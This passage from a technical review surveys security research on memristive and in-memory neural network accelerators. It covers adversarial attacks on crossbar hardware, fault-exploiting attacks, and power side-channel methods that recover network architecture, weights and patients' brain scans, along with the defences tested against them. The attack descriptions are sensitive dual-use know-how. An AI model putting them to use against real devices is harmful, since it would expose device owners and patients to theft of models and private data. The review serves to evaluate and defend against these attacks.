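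Roy and colleagues tested three ResNet image classifiers. One sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into 10 classes, another sorted those of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes, and the third was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacker ran 30 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. In the main white-box test, the attacker knew all the weights but assumed that the classifier would run on a digital chip. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on the most distorted array. Its last column gives the accuracy against a better-informed attacker, who had a matching model of the array.

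| Data set | No attack, digital | No attack, crossbar | Attack, digital | Attack, crossbar ignored | Attack, crossbar modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44 | 88.34 | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.42 | 55.48 | 5.78 | 28.47 | 9.73 |
| ImageNet | 69.56 | 62.50 | 0.40 | 10.30 | 0.80 |

Against the attacker who ignored the crossbar, the gains over digital hardware were 35.34, 22.69 and 9.90 percentage points. However, the CIFAR-100 network lost almost 16 points on unaltered images. The gains also depended on the distortion, as the array with a factor of 0.07 kept 17.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the digital network.

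The gains shrink quickly as the perturbation limit rises. At 2/255, the most distorted array kept 17.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.50% on ImageNet, and beyond that limit none of the arrays recovered any accuracy. A limit of 1/255 is far below the usual 8/255.

The crossbar looked strongest against the gradient-free Square attack. With perturbations limited to 4/255 and up to 1,000 queries per image, Square cut the digital CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.29%, but the most distorted array still scored 71.18% on the same images. Roy and colleagues conclude that the hardware must protect the network by changing its answers, since Square doesn't use gradients that the hardware could hide. But the attacker queried the digital network, and Square stops as soon as it finds an error. Many of its images therefore probably lie just across the digital network's class boundary, where almost any change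 to the network could correct their classification.

Roy and colleagues also compared the crossbar with software defences, again using an attacker unaware of the defences. Rounding each input pixel to 4 bits gave 55.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the crossbar. Switching off neurons at random gave 64.26%, and randomly resizing and padding the image gave 44.3% on ImageNet. Both random defences beat the crossbar, but attacks using expectation over transformation had already broken them, so a good score against an unaware attacker is weak evidence of robustness.

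### Putting the crossbar in the loop

A hardware-in-the-loop attack uses the target hardware, or a model of it, to craft an adversarial image. In the version Roy and colleagues tried, the attacker runs each image forward through the crossbar model and records the values inside the network. The array can't run backwards, so the attacker computes the gradient as if every multiplication had been exact. Attackers can handle a converter's rounding in much the same way.

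With a matching crossbar model, the gain on CIFAR-10 fell from 35.34 to 9.20 points. It fell to 3.95 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.40 points on ImageNet. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 1.87%.

Some of the remaining 9.20 points may be real protection, but some may come from the attack computing its gradient as if the array were exact. The crossbar model was itself a small neural network, and therefore differentiable, so a stronger attack could have passed the gradient through it.

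An attacker who models the wrong array can do worse than one who ignores the hardware. Images prepared on the most distorted array left the least distorted one with 43.45% accuracy, compared with 17.56% when the attacker ignored the hardware. Against the array with intermediate distortion, however, the wrong model still helped the attacker, cutting accuracy from 46.12% to 31.78%.

The crossbar was least accurate against an attacker who never saw the weights. This attacker queried the crossbar version, trained three surrogates on its output scores, and ran PGD on the surrogates with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 1.27%, compared with 18.91% for the digital network when it was attacked using surrogates trained on its own scores. This gap may only mean that the crossbar's scores produced better surrogates, because the same images also cut accuracy to 1.95% on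 the least distorted array, which behaves almost like a digital chip. The CIFAR-100 results are stronger evidence of a hardware-specific effect, because accuracy fell to 2.17% on the array the attacker had queried but only to 8.54% on the least distorted one.

Square also recovered much of its strength once it could query the crossbar. With perturbations limited to 8/255, accuracy on the matching array was 66.60%, about the same as the digital network's 67.50%. Because simulating an array is slow, Roy and colleagues allowed only 30 queries per image in this test, so neither figure is a good guide to what an attacker with many more queries could do.

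### A measure that rewards lost accuracy

*Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee and Panda, 2020), the Yale study, used a simpler crossbar model that combined fixed wire, driver and readout resistances with random variation of 10% in each cell's conductance. The networks were VGGs, another common type, and the arrays ranged from 16 by 16 to 64 by 64 cells. Bhattacharjee and Panda report robustness gains of more than 10 to 20 percentage points, with larger arrays doing better. *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2021) repeats this finding for one of the networks.

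The robustness gains depend on the metric. Bhattacharjee and Panda use "adversarial loss", the accuracy without an attack minus the accuracy under attack, and call a network more robust if its loss is smaller. Suppose a digital network scores 87% without an attack and its crossbar version 74%, and an attack reduces both to zero. The loss is 87 points for the digital network and 74 for the crossbar version, so the crossbar version counts as 13 points more robust, even though both misclassify every input under attack.

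In the Purdue results against the attacker with a matching model, the CIFAR-100 network was 3.95 points more accurate on the crossbar than on digital hardware. But measured by adversarial loss, the gain would be 19.89 points, mostly because the crossbar had lost so much accuracy before the attack. In the Yale simulations, accuracy without an attack fell most on large arrays and difficult data sets. The reported gains were also largest on the 64-by-64 arrays under PGD, and reached 11 to 37% on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of the three data sets.

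Bhattacharjee and Panda tested an attacker who knew the crossbar, and this attacker usually did worse than one who ignored the crossbar. With PGD at 8/255 on the 64-by-64 array, the adversarial loss was 67.38 points for the informed attacker and 70.58 for the uninformed one. Both faced the same array, so the accuracy lost to the array itself can't explain the difference. An attack that gets weaker with more knowledge is probably not working properly. The simulation writes the distorted conductances back into the network as altered weights, so an attacker who has the simulation should be able to compute a useful gradient.

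They attribute the protection to a term that the distortion adds to the output current, which changes the gradient and therefore the direction of the perturbation. This explains why images crafted on the digital network transfer poorly, but not why an attacker who differentiates the distorted network should fail, since that attacker would be using the correct gradient.

### Networks already trained to resist attacks

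The strongest general defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which the developer crafts adversarial images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. A crossbar would be most useful if it added to this defence. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarially trained networks on the two more distorted arrays from the earlier Purdue study. Each network was trained on attacks with a limit of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 or 8/255.

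On the most distorted crossbar array, adversarially trained networks lost an average of 10.3 points of accuracy without any attack, compared with 6.4 for ordinary networks. One adversarially trained network lost 20.12 points. Errors made up a larger share of the signal in these networks' later layers. Adversarial training helps a network withstand changes to its input, but it seems to make the network more sensitive to internal errors.

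Under a PGD attack, the crossbar lowered accuracy when the attack stayed within the limit used in training, and usually raised it beyond that limit. One CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 scored 69.42% on digital hardware and 66.26% on the most distorted array under a 2/255 attack. At 8/255, the crossbar raised the network's accuracy from 16.2% to 27.79%, the largest gain against PGD. One exception was a CIFAR-100 network trained at 6/255, which lost 1.91 points when attacked at 8/255.

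Tao and colleagues argue that a developer can use this effect to train with a lower limit and rely on the crossbar for the rest of the protection. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that training with a higher limit works better. The network trained at 2/255 scored 75.98% on the most distorted array without an attack, and 27.79% under attack at 8/255. The same network trained at 6/255 and run on digital hardware scored 75.22% and 37.69%. Training alone therefore gave about ten points more accuracy under attack, with nearly the same accuracy without one. This comparison favours the crossbar, because the attacker in all these tests did not know it was there.

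Tao and colleagues also tested whether random noise would work as well as the crossbar's errors. They added Gaussian noise to each layer of a digital network, matching the average and spread of those errors. The gain peaked at 4.85 points, less than half the crossbar's gain. The crossbar's errors tend to shrink the outputs and depend on the data, so they change the network more systematically than noise does. These errors should also be easier for an attacker to learn.

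### Attacks that exploit device errors

Memory cells can also differ from their neighbours or stick at one conductance. A network usually tolerates a few such cells, and the user may never notice them. In *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit these cells.

Their attack, VADER, starts with an ordinary PGD image that an adversarially trained network resists. The attacker then measures which cells of the victim's chip deviate from their intended values, using a test method that exploits the sneak paths between cells. With this map, the attacker can compute two gradients for each pixel:

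$$g_d = \nabla_x L_{\text{chip}} - \nabla_x L_{\text{digital}}$$

Here $L_{\text{chip}}$ is the loss of the network with the measured deviations and $L_{\text{digital}}$ is the loss without them. VADER picks the pixel with the largest $g_d$, changes it in the direction that increases the difference between the losses, and continues with further pixels until the chip makes a mistake or ten pixels have been changed. In effect, it searches for an image that the digital network classifies correctly but this particular chip does not.

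VADER fooled the simulated chip almost every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. As a control, Lv and colleagues repeated the procedure with the digital gradient in place of $g_d$, which did only slightly better than plain PGD. Knowing the device errors therefore made a large difference. The control would have been more convincing with the full gradient of the faulty network, which an ordinary white-box attacker would use after mapping the chip.

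The figure of almost 100% cannot be compared with the PGD results of the other studies, because VADER limits the number of pixels it changes but not the size of each change. Lv and colleagues consider the changes too slight to notice, but Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*, point out that the method can turn a black pixel white and leave visible gaps in the strokes of a digit.

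Lv and colleagues also report that RRAM errors weaken a network against plain PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 49.68% on a graphics processor and 30.90% on the simulated RRAM chip. Device errors may not explain the whole gap, which appears to contradict the Purdue result, because the chip version had also been trained to tolerate those errors. Its accuracy without an attack was higher, at 91.13% compared with 85.11%, and the extra training is the probable reason, since device errors are unlikely to improve a network by six points. Adversarial training normally lowers ordinary accuracy, so the extra training may have raised accuracy partly by undoing some of the protection from adversarial training. On MNIST, the chip version lost only 1.18 points under attack.

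Shang and colleagues simulated more realistic device errors in an adversarially trained network on MNIST, using 500 test images and 20 random error patterns for each setting. They stored each weight in a pair of cells, as real chips often do, whereas Lv's earlier work used one cell per weight. If one cell of a pair sticks, the weight sometimes stays the same, so the attack works less well than the number of faulty cells would suggest. Ordinary variation in conductance helped the attacker more than stuck cells did, lowering the worst accuracy to 49.4%, compared with 60.5% for the original attack on stuck cells.

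An attacker could also create errors on purpose. Shang and colleagues suggest heating the chip to increase the number of faulty cells, or switching off the arrays that hold the least significant bits of the weights, in designs that allow this to save energy. Errors in the convolutional layers near the input helped the attacker nearly as much as errors throughout the network, although these layers held less than 1% of the weights. But the attack became weaker if the whole chip had errors and the attacker mapped only some layers. McLemore, Sunbury and colleagues (2023) also explore turning device errors against the network in *Exploiting device-level non-idealities for adversarial attacks on ReRAM-based neural networks*.

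All these attacks require a map of one chip's errors, so the attacker must have access to the chip's read or test circuits. The images probably work poorly on other chips, since Lv and colleagues found that VADER images hardly disturbed the network without those errors. They propose including the chip's own errors in adversarial training and report that this protects against VADER. The defence would require separate training for each chip.

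### Choosing pixels from the supply current

An attacker needs deep access to the chip to map its cells, but much less to read its supply current. Merkel used single-layer networks to simulate what an attacker could do with the row sums of an ideal crossbar, treating each sum as the total magnitude of the weights attached to one input.

The totals predict fairly well which pixels matter on average. Their correlation with the average sensitivity of the loss to each pixel was 0.92 to 0.98 on MNIST test images and 0.87 to 0.91 on CIFAR-10. For individual images, the correlation was much lower, at 0.52 to 0.70 on MNIST and 0.26 to 0.33 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who sees only the current can therefore find a pixel that usually matters, but cannot tell whether it matters for a particular image.

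Changing the pixel with the largest total did more damage than changing a random one. It did less damage than an attack with the true gradient, because an attacker can't tell from the current whether to make the pixel brighter or darker. The chance of guessing ten independent directions correctly is 1 in 1,024, and Merkel found that the attack tended to become less successful as it changed more pixels.

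Power readings were more useful to an attacker who could also see the outputs. Merkel trained a surrogate to match both the target's outputs and its current, then attacked the surrogate with a single gradient step. On MNIST, the power data improved the attack by up to about 20% when the attacker saw the full output scores. On CIFAR-10, the best improvement was about 6%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

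Power readings helped the attacker most at moderate numbers of queries. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an attacker with the exact scores for 784 independent images can solve for the weights of a single linear layer without them. A deeper network's weights are harder to recover from its scores, so power readings might remain useful over more queries, but Merkel did not simulate deeper networks.

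### Detecting attacks from the currents

A defender can also read the currents. *DetectX* (Moitra and Panda, 2021) sums the magnitudes of the column outputs in a network's first layer to flag adversarial images. In an ordinary network, this sum is slightly higher for adversarial images than for clean ones, but the ranges overlap too much for the sum to be useful.

Moitra and Panda therefore retrain the first layer to push the sums apart, towards 0.1 for clean images and 0.6 for adversarial ones. They then freeze that layer and train the rest to classify clean and weakly attacked images. On the chip, a small digital circuit computes the sum, looks up the probability that such a sum belongs to a clean image, and accepts the image with that probability. The circuit uses 10 to 25 times less energy than detectors that are neural networks.

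In simulation, DetectX detected strong attacks almost perfectly but had more difficulty with weaker ones. With PGD at 8/255 in steps of 2/255, 9.1% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images escaped detection and were misclassified, compared with 53.2% misclassified by an ordinary network. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 59.4% and 88%. The retraining also reduced accuracy on clean images from 87% to 80.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.5% to 42.2% on Tiny ImageNet. These tests assumed cells without conductance variation. In a separate test, detection was worse on RRAM arrays with variation than on SRAM arrays, where the weights hardly vary.

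Moitra and Panda argue that DetectX is immune to attacks aimed at the detector because it contains no neural network, but they do not report testing such an attack. Their white-box attacker tried only to cause a wrong classification and did not try to keep the current low.

The argument for immunity does not seem right. An attacker doesn't need the detector to be a neural network, only to know how the sum changes with each pixel, and that follows directly from the first-layer weights. The attacker could maximise

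$$L(x,y) - \lambda\,\big|S(x) - S_{\text{clean}}\big|$$

where $S(x)$ is the current sum for image $x$, $S_{\text{clean}}$ is a typical value for clean images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection.

The small crossbar from the start of the report shows that such an attack is possible. Its columns carried 5 and 10 µA. Lowering the first row to 0.18 V and raising the second to 0.12 V changes these currents to 5.4 and 9.6 µA. The output, which is the difference between the two currents, moves in the attacker's favour, but their sum stays at 15 µA. DetectX's retrained first layer might make such changes harder to find in a real image, but only a test against an adaptive attacker could show how much harder.

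### Why the results differ

The simulated errors, the training of the network and the attacker all vary from study to study.

| Study | Errors in the simulated array | Training | What the attacker knows about the array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Resistances and voltage-dependent cells | Ordinary | Nothing, or a matching or wrong model |
| Bhattacharjee and Panda | Resistances and random cell variation | Ordinary | Nothing, or the full model |
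| Tao and colleagues | As in Roy and colleagues | Ordinary and adversarial | Nothing |
| Lv and colleagues | Faulty and deviating cells | Adversarial, plus tolerance of device errors | Nothing, or the measured errors of the victim's chip |
| Shang and colleagues | Stuck cells, cell variation, lost low bits | Adversarial | Nothing, or the measured errors of the victim's chip |

The attacker's knowledge explains most of the disagreement between studies. Robustness gains are large when the attacker prepares images for a digital chip. They shrink when the attacker has a model of the array, and an attacker who has mapped the individual chip can exploit its errors. Any difference between the network the attacker studied and the one that runs will spoil some attacks, but an attacker who knows enough about the difference can target it.

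Epsilon, the limit on how much the attacker can change the image, matters almost as much. For ordinary networks, the gains against PGD are large only when epsilon is very small. For adversarially trained networks, they mostly appear when epsilon exceeds the value used in training, where the network already fails on many images. The studies of device errors do not use a comparable limit, and they also define success differently. Lv and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the network would have misclassified without an attack, whereas Shang and colleagues report the fall in accuracy.

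The data set affects the size of these results, though not in a consistent direction. The gain Roy and colleagues found at 1/255 was smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the digital network had almost no accuracy left under attack. Shang and colleagues tested only MNIST, whose small grey digits are far simpler than camera images.

Wire resistance distorts every chip of one design in a similar way, so an attacker can learn the distortion from a sample, but device variation differs from chip to chip. A simulation that draws new device errors for every image would treat this variation as noise to average out. *RACE-AIMC* (2026), a study of accuracy on analog edge hardware, instead keeps each simulated chip's errors fixed across calls, because a real chip does not get new device errors with each image.

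Simulation cannot establish how accurately an attacker could model a real chip. When Roy and colleagues give the attacker a matching crossbar, the match is perfect because the same equations produce both arrays. A real attacker would have an approximate model or would have to query the chip. In their CIFAR-10 tests, a mismatch between arrays could make the difference between 28.84% and 43.45% accuracy, so the outcome on real hardware depends heavily on how closely the attacker can model the chip.

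## Simulated theft of models and private inputs

An attacker who wants to model a chip closely must first find out which network it runs. On a graphics processor, the traffic between processor and memory reveals much of this. An analog accelerator has no such traffic because the weights never move. But each layer has its own arrays, and the power they draw depends on the layer's shape.

### Reading the architecture from power traces

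In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) simulated an RRAM accelerator and worked out the complete structure of a small image classifier from its power traces. Each tile of the simulated chip has a 128-by-128 array and four ADCs. An 8-bit weight takes four columns, because the chip separates positive from negative values and splits each into two 4-bit halves. The attacker knows how a tile works but nothing about the network. They can choose the inputs, wait for the chip to finish one before sending the next, and record the power of each tile separately.

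Inputs enter a tile one bit at a time. For each bit, the trace shows a short burst as the rows switch on, a few quiet nanoseconds while the column currents settle, and then dense switching as the ADCs convert the results.

Wang and colleagues start by sorting the tiles into layers. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by the weight matrix once per image, while a convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and multiplies again at every position. They can therefore identify the type of layer from the number of multiplications. Tiles that start at the same moment belong to the same layer, and the layers follow the order of their start times. The 23 active tiles form two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

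The number of ADC conversions shows how wide a layer is, because the ADCs convert only the columns in use. A full tile has 128 columns and subtracts each negative column from its positive partner before conversion. This leaves 64 values, so each of the tile's four ADCs runs 16 times. In the first fully connected layer, 4 of the 16 tiles stopped after 12 conversions, which corresponds to 96 columns. The tiles must therefore form a four-by-four grid with one partly filled column of tiles, and the layer has (3 × 128 + 96) / 4 = 120 outputs.

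The attacker can find the width of the first filter by counting multiplications. The layer performed 28 × 28 of them on an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and a filter five pixels wide fits into 28 positions along each side. For the second convolutional layer, the attacker doesn't know the input size and has to infer the filter's width from power. This layer has six input channels, so a filter of width $K$ fills $6K^2$ rows, which is 96 rows for a width of 4, 150 for 5 and 216 for 6. Average array power is roughly proportional to the number of rows in use. With 150 rows, the first tile is full and the second holds 22 rows, so the second should draw about 17% as much power as the first. A rough estimate is enough, because anything between about 122 and 181 rows rounds to a width of 5. The method gave the right width for all the input images shown, although the power varied from image to image.

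Pooling, which shrinks the image between layers, runs in digital logic and leaves no trace in the arrays. The sizes of the neighbouring layers were consistent with either two-by-two pooling or no pooling and an unusual filter spacing. The second layer started after a delay, which suggested pooling.

The recovered structure matched the real network, a classic design called LeNet. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work on any network built from the same three kinds of layer, but they tested it only on LeNet. Many newer networks have parallel branches, where different layers could start at the same time and disrupt the sorting step.

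Noise and slow sampling mainly affected the column counts. The attack tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 2 milliwatts (mW) at 10 billion samples a second, but at 500 million it worked fully only without noise. It failed first on fully connected layers, because they perform only one multiplication, which gives the attacker a single chance to find the boundary between the array and ADC phases.

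Ordinary laboratory oscilloscopes are fast enough for this, but the attacker also needs a separate trace for each tile, and a probe at the supply pin would record all 23 tiles together. Wang and colleagues suggest using a fine electromagnetic probe, since tiles of this size can be half a millimetre wide, or etching away the chip's protective layer to reach the power lines.

### Rebuilding a patient's scan

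The first layer also processes the user's data directly. In *PowerGAN*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated the same kind of chip running a network that finds brain tumours, and reconstructed patients' scans from the first layer's power consumption. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, but must first run other brain scans on the chip and record the power consumption for each, then control the pace of the inputs while the chip processes the victim's scan.

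Each pixel is an 8-bit number, so it takes eight passes. In each pass, a row is either at a fixed voltage $V$ or at zero, depending on one bit of its pixel. The attacker multiplies the array power of each pass, $P_b$, by the value of its bit and adds up the results. With the row sums $S_i$ from the power equation for an ideal crossbar, this gives

$$\sum_{b=0}^{7} 2^b P_b = V^2 \sum_i S_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the full value of pixel $i$. For example, a pixel with the value 5 is 101 in binary. If its row sum is 50 µS and $V$ is 0.2 V, the row draws 2 µW in the first and third passes. The weighted total is 2 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 10 µW, which is proportional to 5.

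The filter passes over every position in the scan, so the attacker gets one such total per position and can arrange the totals as a picture. Each total is a weighted sum over a small patch of pixels, and the weights (the row sums) are never negative, so the picture is in effect a blurred copy of the scan.

The attacker gets a second picture from the energy the ADCs use, which depends on the numbers they produce. This picture has less detail because noise makes the 32 rounds of conversion hard to tell apart, so the attacker has to add them together.

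Many different patches have the same weighted sum, so the relation between input and power cannot be one-to-one for a single position, although Wang and colleagues call it that. The overlap between neighbouring patches removes some of the ambiguity, and knowing what brains usually look like helps resolve the rest.

A generative adversarial network supplies that knowledge. It has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. Wang and colleagues used pix2pix, an existing design that translates one kind of picture into another. The generator receives the two power maps and produces a scan. The discriminator rates the realism of 70-by-70-pixel patches, which trains the generator to get local detail right. They trained the system on 3,143 images.

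They then added noise with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the maximum signal, or about 51 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. At 20%, the array map showed only the outline of the skull with noise inside it. The generator still restored the overall structure of the brain and the tumour region, but it slightly blurred the folds of the cortex, left some out and added false ones.

Wang and colleagues support these reconstructions with example scans but give no similarity scores over the whole test set. The test may also have been too easy, because they split the images at random and the public collection they used contains many slices from each patient. If slices of the same brain ended up in both the training and test sets, the generator was tested on images similar to those it was trained on.

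### Recovering weights from resistive arrays

Stealing the weights takes more than one trace. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) simulates an attack on deep networks that recovers the weights one at a time, in the order the network uses them. The attacker must already know the number and type of layers, and a single mistake can spread to all the weights recovered after it.

Sapui simulated the attack on analog columns that multiply, add, and pass the result through a tanh circuit, which flattens large positive and negative values. The attacker correlates predicted and observed power first while the column wire charges and then while the tanh circuit responds. For RRAM, the correlation was 0.21 to 0.27 during charging and 0.14 to 0.18 during the tanh response. For magnetic cells, it was 0.18 to 0.23 and 0.11 to 0.15, respectively.

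Using the trace formula with a confidence of five standard deviations, Sapui converts these correlations into estimates of 343 to 772 traces for the first moment and 772 to 2,067 for the second. In separate attack runs, the median number of traces was 360 with a 6-bit ADC and 540 with a 10-bit ADC. After 1,000 traces, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the 6-bit ADC and 90% of the time with the 10-bit ADC.

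Extra capacitors on the supply did not protect the weights. For RRAM, they raised the correlation at the first moment from 0.21 to 0.27, probably because they filter out fast switching noise and leave the slow array current. Sapui writes that the capacitors make the tanh signal harder to see, but its reported correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.18.

Sapui also tried a template attack. The attacker records traces for known weights, builds a statistical profile of each weight value, and matches the victim's trace to the closest profile. The profiles used features such as the timing, energy and slope of the signal where the tanh circuit switches. Profiles for different weights remained separable after the supply filtered the signal. On real hardware, the attacker may have to build the profiles on another chip, whose device errors would differ from the victim's.

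Deeper layers leak less because each tanh circuit compresses the signal that the next layer receives. In a simulated three-layer network, the correlation fell from 0.22 in the first layer to 0.17 in the second and 0.12 in the third, while the estimated number of traces needed rose from 517 to 866 and then 1,737. The layers share one power supply, so Sapui divides each trace into one time window per layer before matching profiles.

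A high success rate for each weight can still leave errors in the whole model. With an 8-bit ADC, Sapui's attack succeeded 97% of the time after 1,000 traces. If that were the independent chance of recovering each weight, an attacker would recover all 75 weights of a five-by-five filter with three colour channels only about 10% of the time. A network can tolerate small errors in many of its weights, so this matters less than it would for an encryption key, which a single wrong bit makes useless.

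The earlier *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators* (Sapui and Tahoori, 2024) found the main leak in the ADCs instead of the crossbar array. Leakage appeared within 7,000 simulated traces of the ADCs and within 8,000 of the whole block, but not in a million traces of the crossbar alone. In the dissertation, the correlation is strongest while the array is computing. The results may differ because Sapui and Tahoori predicted power from Hamming weights. Their crossbar also passed Welch's t-test, but grouping the traces differently might have changed that result. Their findings probably mean that the ADCs are easier to attack with standard tools, not that the array is safe.

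Sapui and Tahoori also point out a conflict between reliability and security. A larger gap between a memory cell's high and low resistance reduces the chip's errors but also makes the stored values easier to distinguish from outside.

In *Analog CiM Security Analysis*, Goudzwaard (2025) at Delft attacked a different kind of ADC, in which the input voltage sets the speed of an oscillator. Such a converter generally counts oscillations to produce a number, and each oscillation draws current, so its power use can closely follow the result. The weights were ternary, meaning −1, 0 or +1. The attacker first profiles the distribution of weights in each row, then applies different patterns to the crossbar to find the position of each value. Knowing that a row of four weights contains two zeros, one +1 and one −1 reduces the possible combinations from 81 to 12. The attack recovered every weight in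 a 32-by-4 crossbar, which is much smaller than the arrays on a real accelerator.

### The same theft from a digital array

Designs that compute digitally inside the memory can also leak their weights. In *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024) simulated an attack on a design that stores 4-bit weights in SRAM and sums the products with a tree of digital adders. They recovered all the weights.

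The attacker sets the inputs so that only one weight reaches the adders, and records the power consumption. A clustering algorithm then sorts the traces into five groups by the weight's Hamming weight, the number of bits equal to 1. This identifies the weights 0 and 15, because they are the only 4-bit numbers with Hamming weights of 0 and 4. To separate the rest, the attacker adds a known weight to an unknown one. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 all have a Hamming weight of 1, but adding 15 gives 16, 17, 19 and 23, whose Hamming weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Similarly, adding 1 separates 7, 11, 13 and 14.

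Analog and digital arrays are both vulnerable to these attacks because the weights stay in place while an attacker switches rows on and off. The digital attack relies on exact sums and clear steps in power, and every copy of the chip stores exactly the same numbers. An analog attacker can use the size of the current directly, without adding known weights, but device variation makes neighbouring values harder to tell apart. Digital arithmetic therefore removes the leaks from the array's steady currents and the ADCs, but also removes variation that hinders the attacker. How much this variation matters is uncertain, because Mir and colleagues used noise-free traces and only argue that such clear patterns would survive noise.

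### From stolen weights to training data

An attacker who has the weights can also use them to learn what the training data looked like, in an attack called model inversion. The attacker starts with a blank or random image and repeatedly adjusts it until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. In a face recognition network, each class is a person, so the result may resemble that person without copying any training photograph.

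Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, tested whether analog errors hinder model inversion. In a spiking network, neurons add up incoming pulses over time and fire when the total passes a threshold. Firing is all or nothing, so the attack computes gradients with a smooth approximation, as attackers do for a converter's rounding. Each of its 1,200 steps applies expectation over transformation, with 12 random draws of hardware noise and input pulses. Further loss terms penalise rough images and excessive firing.

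Sorrentino and colleagues used four data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), faces (AT&T Faces) and hand gestures recorded by an event camera (DVS128 Gesture). They simulated RRAM cells with variation, read noise and drift, and 8-bit converters. Moving the digit classifier from software to this simulated hardware changed little. Accuracy fell from 96.31% to 95.9%, and for one example digit, the similarity (SSIM) between the reconstruction and a real image fell from 0.368 to 0.360. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

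They then added faults to the simulated hardware. The table gives the results for MNIST.

| Simulated fault | Accuracy (%) | Similarity (SSIM) | Change in similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 0.328 | 0 |
| Conductance drift | 95.6 | 0.351 | +7.0 |
| Bit errors in the weights | 73.0 | 0.406 | +23.8 |
| Random noise in the weights | 78.9 | 0.211 | −35.7 |
| Shifted firing threshold | 70.2 | 0.498 | +51.8 |
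| Noisy firing threshold | 81.5 | 0.441 | +34.5 |
| Deleted pulses | 70.2 | 0.328 | 0 |
| Inserted pulses | 72.8 | 0.328 | 0 |
| Delayed or advanced pulses | 74.3 | 0.329 | +0.3 |

Shifting the threshold and deleting pulses both reduced accuracy to 70.2%, but only the shifted threshold made the reconstruction more faithful. A fault can damage accuracy without damaging inversion, or the reverse, because accuracy depends on which class scores highest for a real image, while inversion depends on how one class's score changes with each pixel. Randomly deleted pulses, for instance, make a single answer unreliable, but the attacker averages over many runs and may still change each pixel in the same direction. The effect of weight faults is harder to explain, because random noise lowered the similarity while bit errors raised it.

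Some of these changes may come from the attack's settings, which Sorrentino and colleagues kept the same for every fault. In a separate test without faults, removing the penalty on rough images raised the average similarity from 0.323 to 0.401, about as much as the bit errors did, but results varied much more between classes. An attacker who adjusted the settings for noisy weights might therefore lose less than 35.7%.

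The attack also depends on which version of the network the attacker has. For each fault, Sorrentino and colleagues gave the attack a differentiable model of the faulty hardware. But an attacker who has the original weight file can invert the network in software, where noise in the chip's cells has no effect. Noisy weights might therefore protect the training data only from someone who has to work from the chip itself.

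### Defences and the attackers they faced

Some simulated defences add noise to hide the power signal. The 20% noise in PowerGAN was meant to represent both such a defence and measurement error, and the generator still worked after training on equally noisy data. Random noise is more effective against theft of inputs than theft of weights, because a private scan may pass through the chip only once, leaving the attacker no repeated traces to average. Sapui added small random noise at the input of an 8-bit ADC, which raised the median number of traces needed for the correlation attack from 430 to 690. That is only a short delay for an attacker with physical access to the device.

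*ARMOR-IMC* (Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi, 2026) takes the same approach with a larger random current, in simulations of magnetic arrays running a small digit classifier. Moving important weights away from unreliable parts of the array restored much of the accuracy lost to faults but left the power leakage unchanged. Adding exactly enough current to bring every image to the same total power cut the variation between images by more than 96%, but this requires the chip to know in advance how much power each image will draw. The final design adds a random 0.2 to 0.4 watts during each inference, which raises power use by 6.5%.

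Averaging repeated measurements reduces independent noise, but it would reveal nothing if the power were perfectly balanced. Chowdhury and colleagues argue the reverse, that fixed balancing is open to averaging and fresh randomness prevents it, which seems to be mistaken. Their added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.058 watts, and averaging 100 runs of the same image reduces this to 0.006 watts. For comparison, the average power for the digits 0 and 6 differed by 0.074 watts before the defence. The researchers measured only how much the power varied and overlapped, and did not run a correlation attack. Their measurements concern the inputs, so they provide no direct evidence about the weights.

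Balancing works better in simulation but uses more power. Sapui and Tahoori duplicated the ADCs' comparators, which decide whether a voltage is above or below a reference, and swapped the inputs of each duplicate so that the pair draws a more constant current. A correlation attack and Welch's t-test then detected no leakage in a million traces. The defence increased power by 50.25%, compared with 100% for duplicating the whole block. However, the same two methods had also detected no leakage from the unprotected crossbar. An attacker with a better model of the crossbar's own current might not need leakage from the comparators.

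Goudzwaard protected the oscillator-based ADC with a circuit that keeps its total current constant, but this used a large amount of extra energy. An alternative adds less energy use, though still a significant amount. It draws dummy currents that imitate those of other possible results, and chooses them with a physical unclonable function (PUF) made from memristors.

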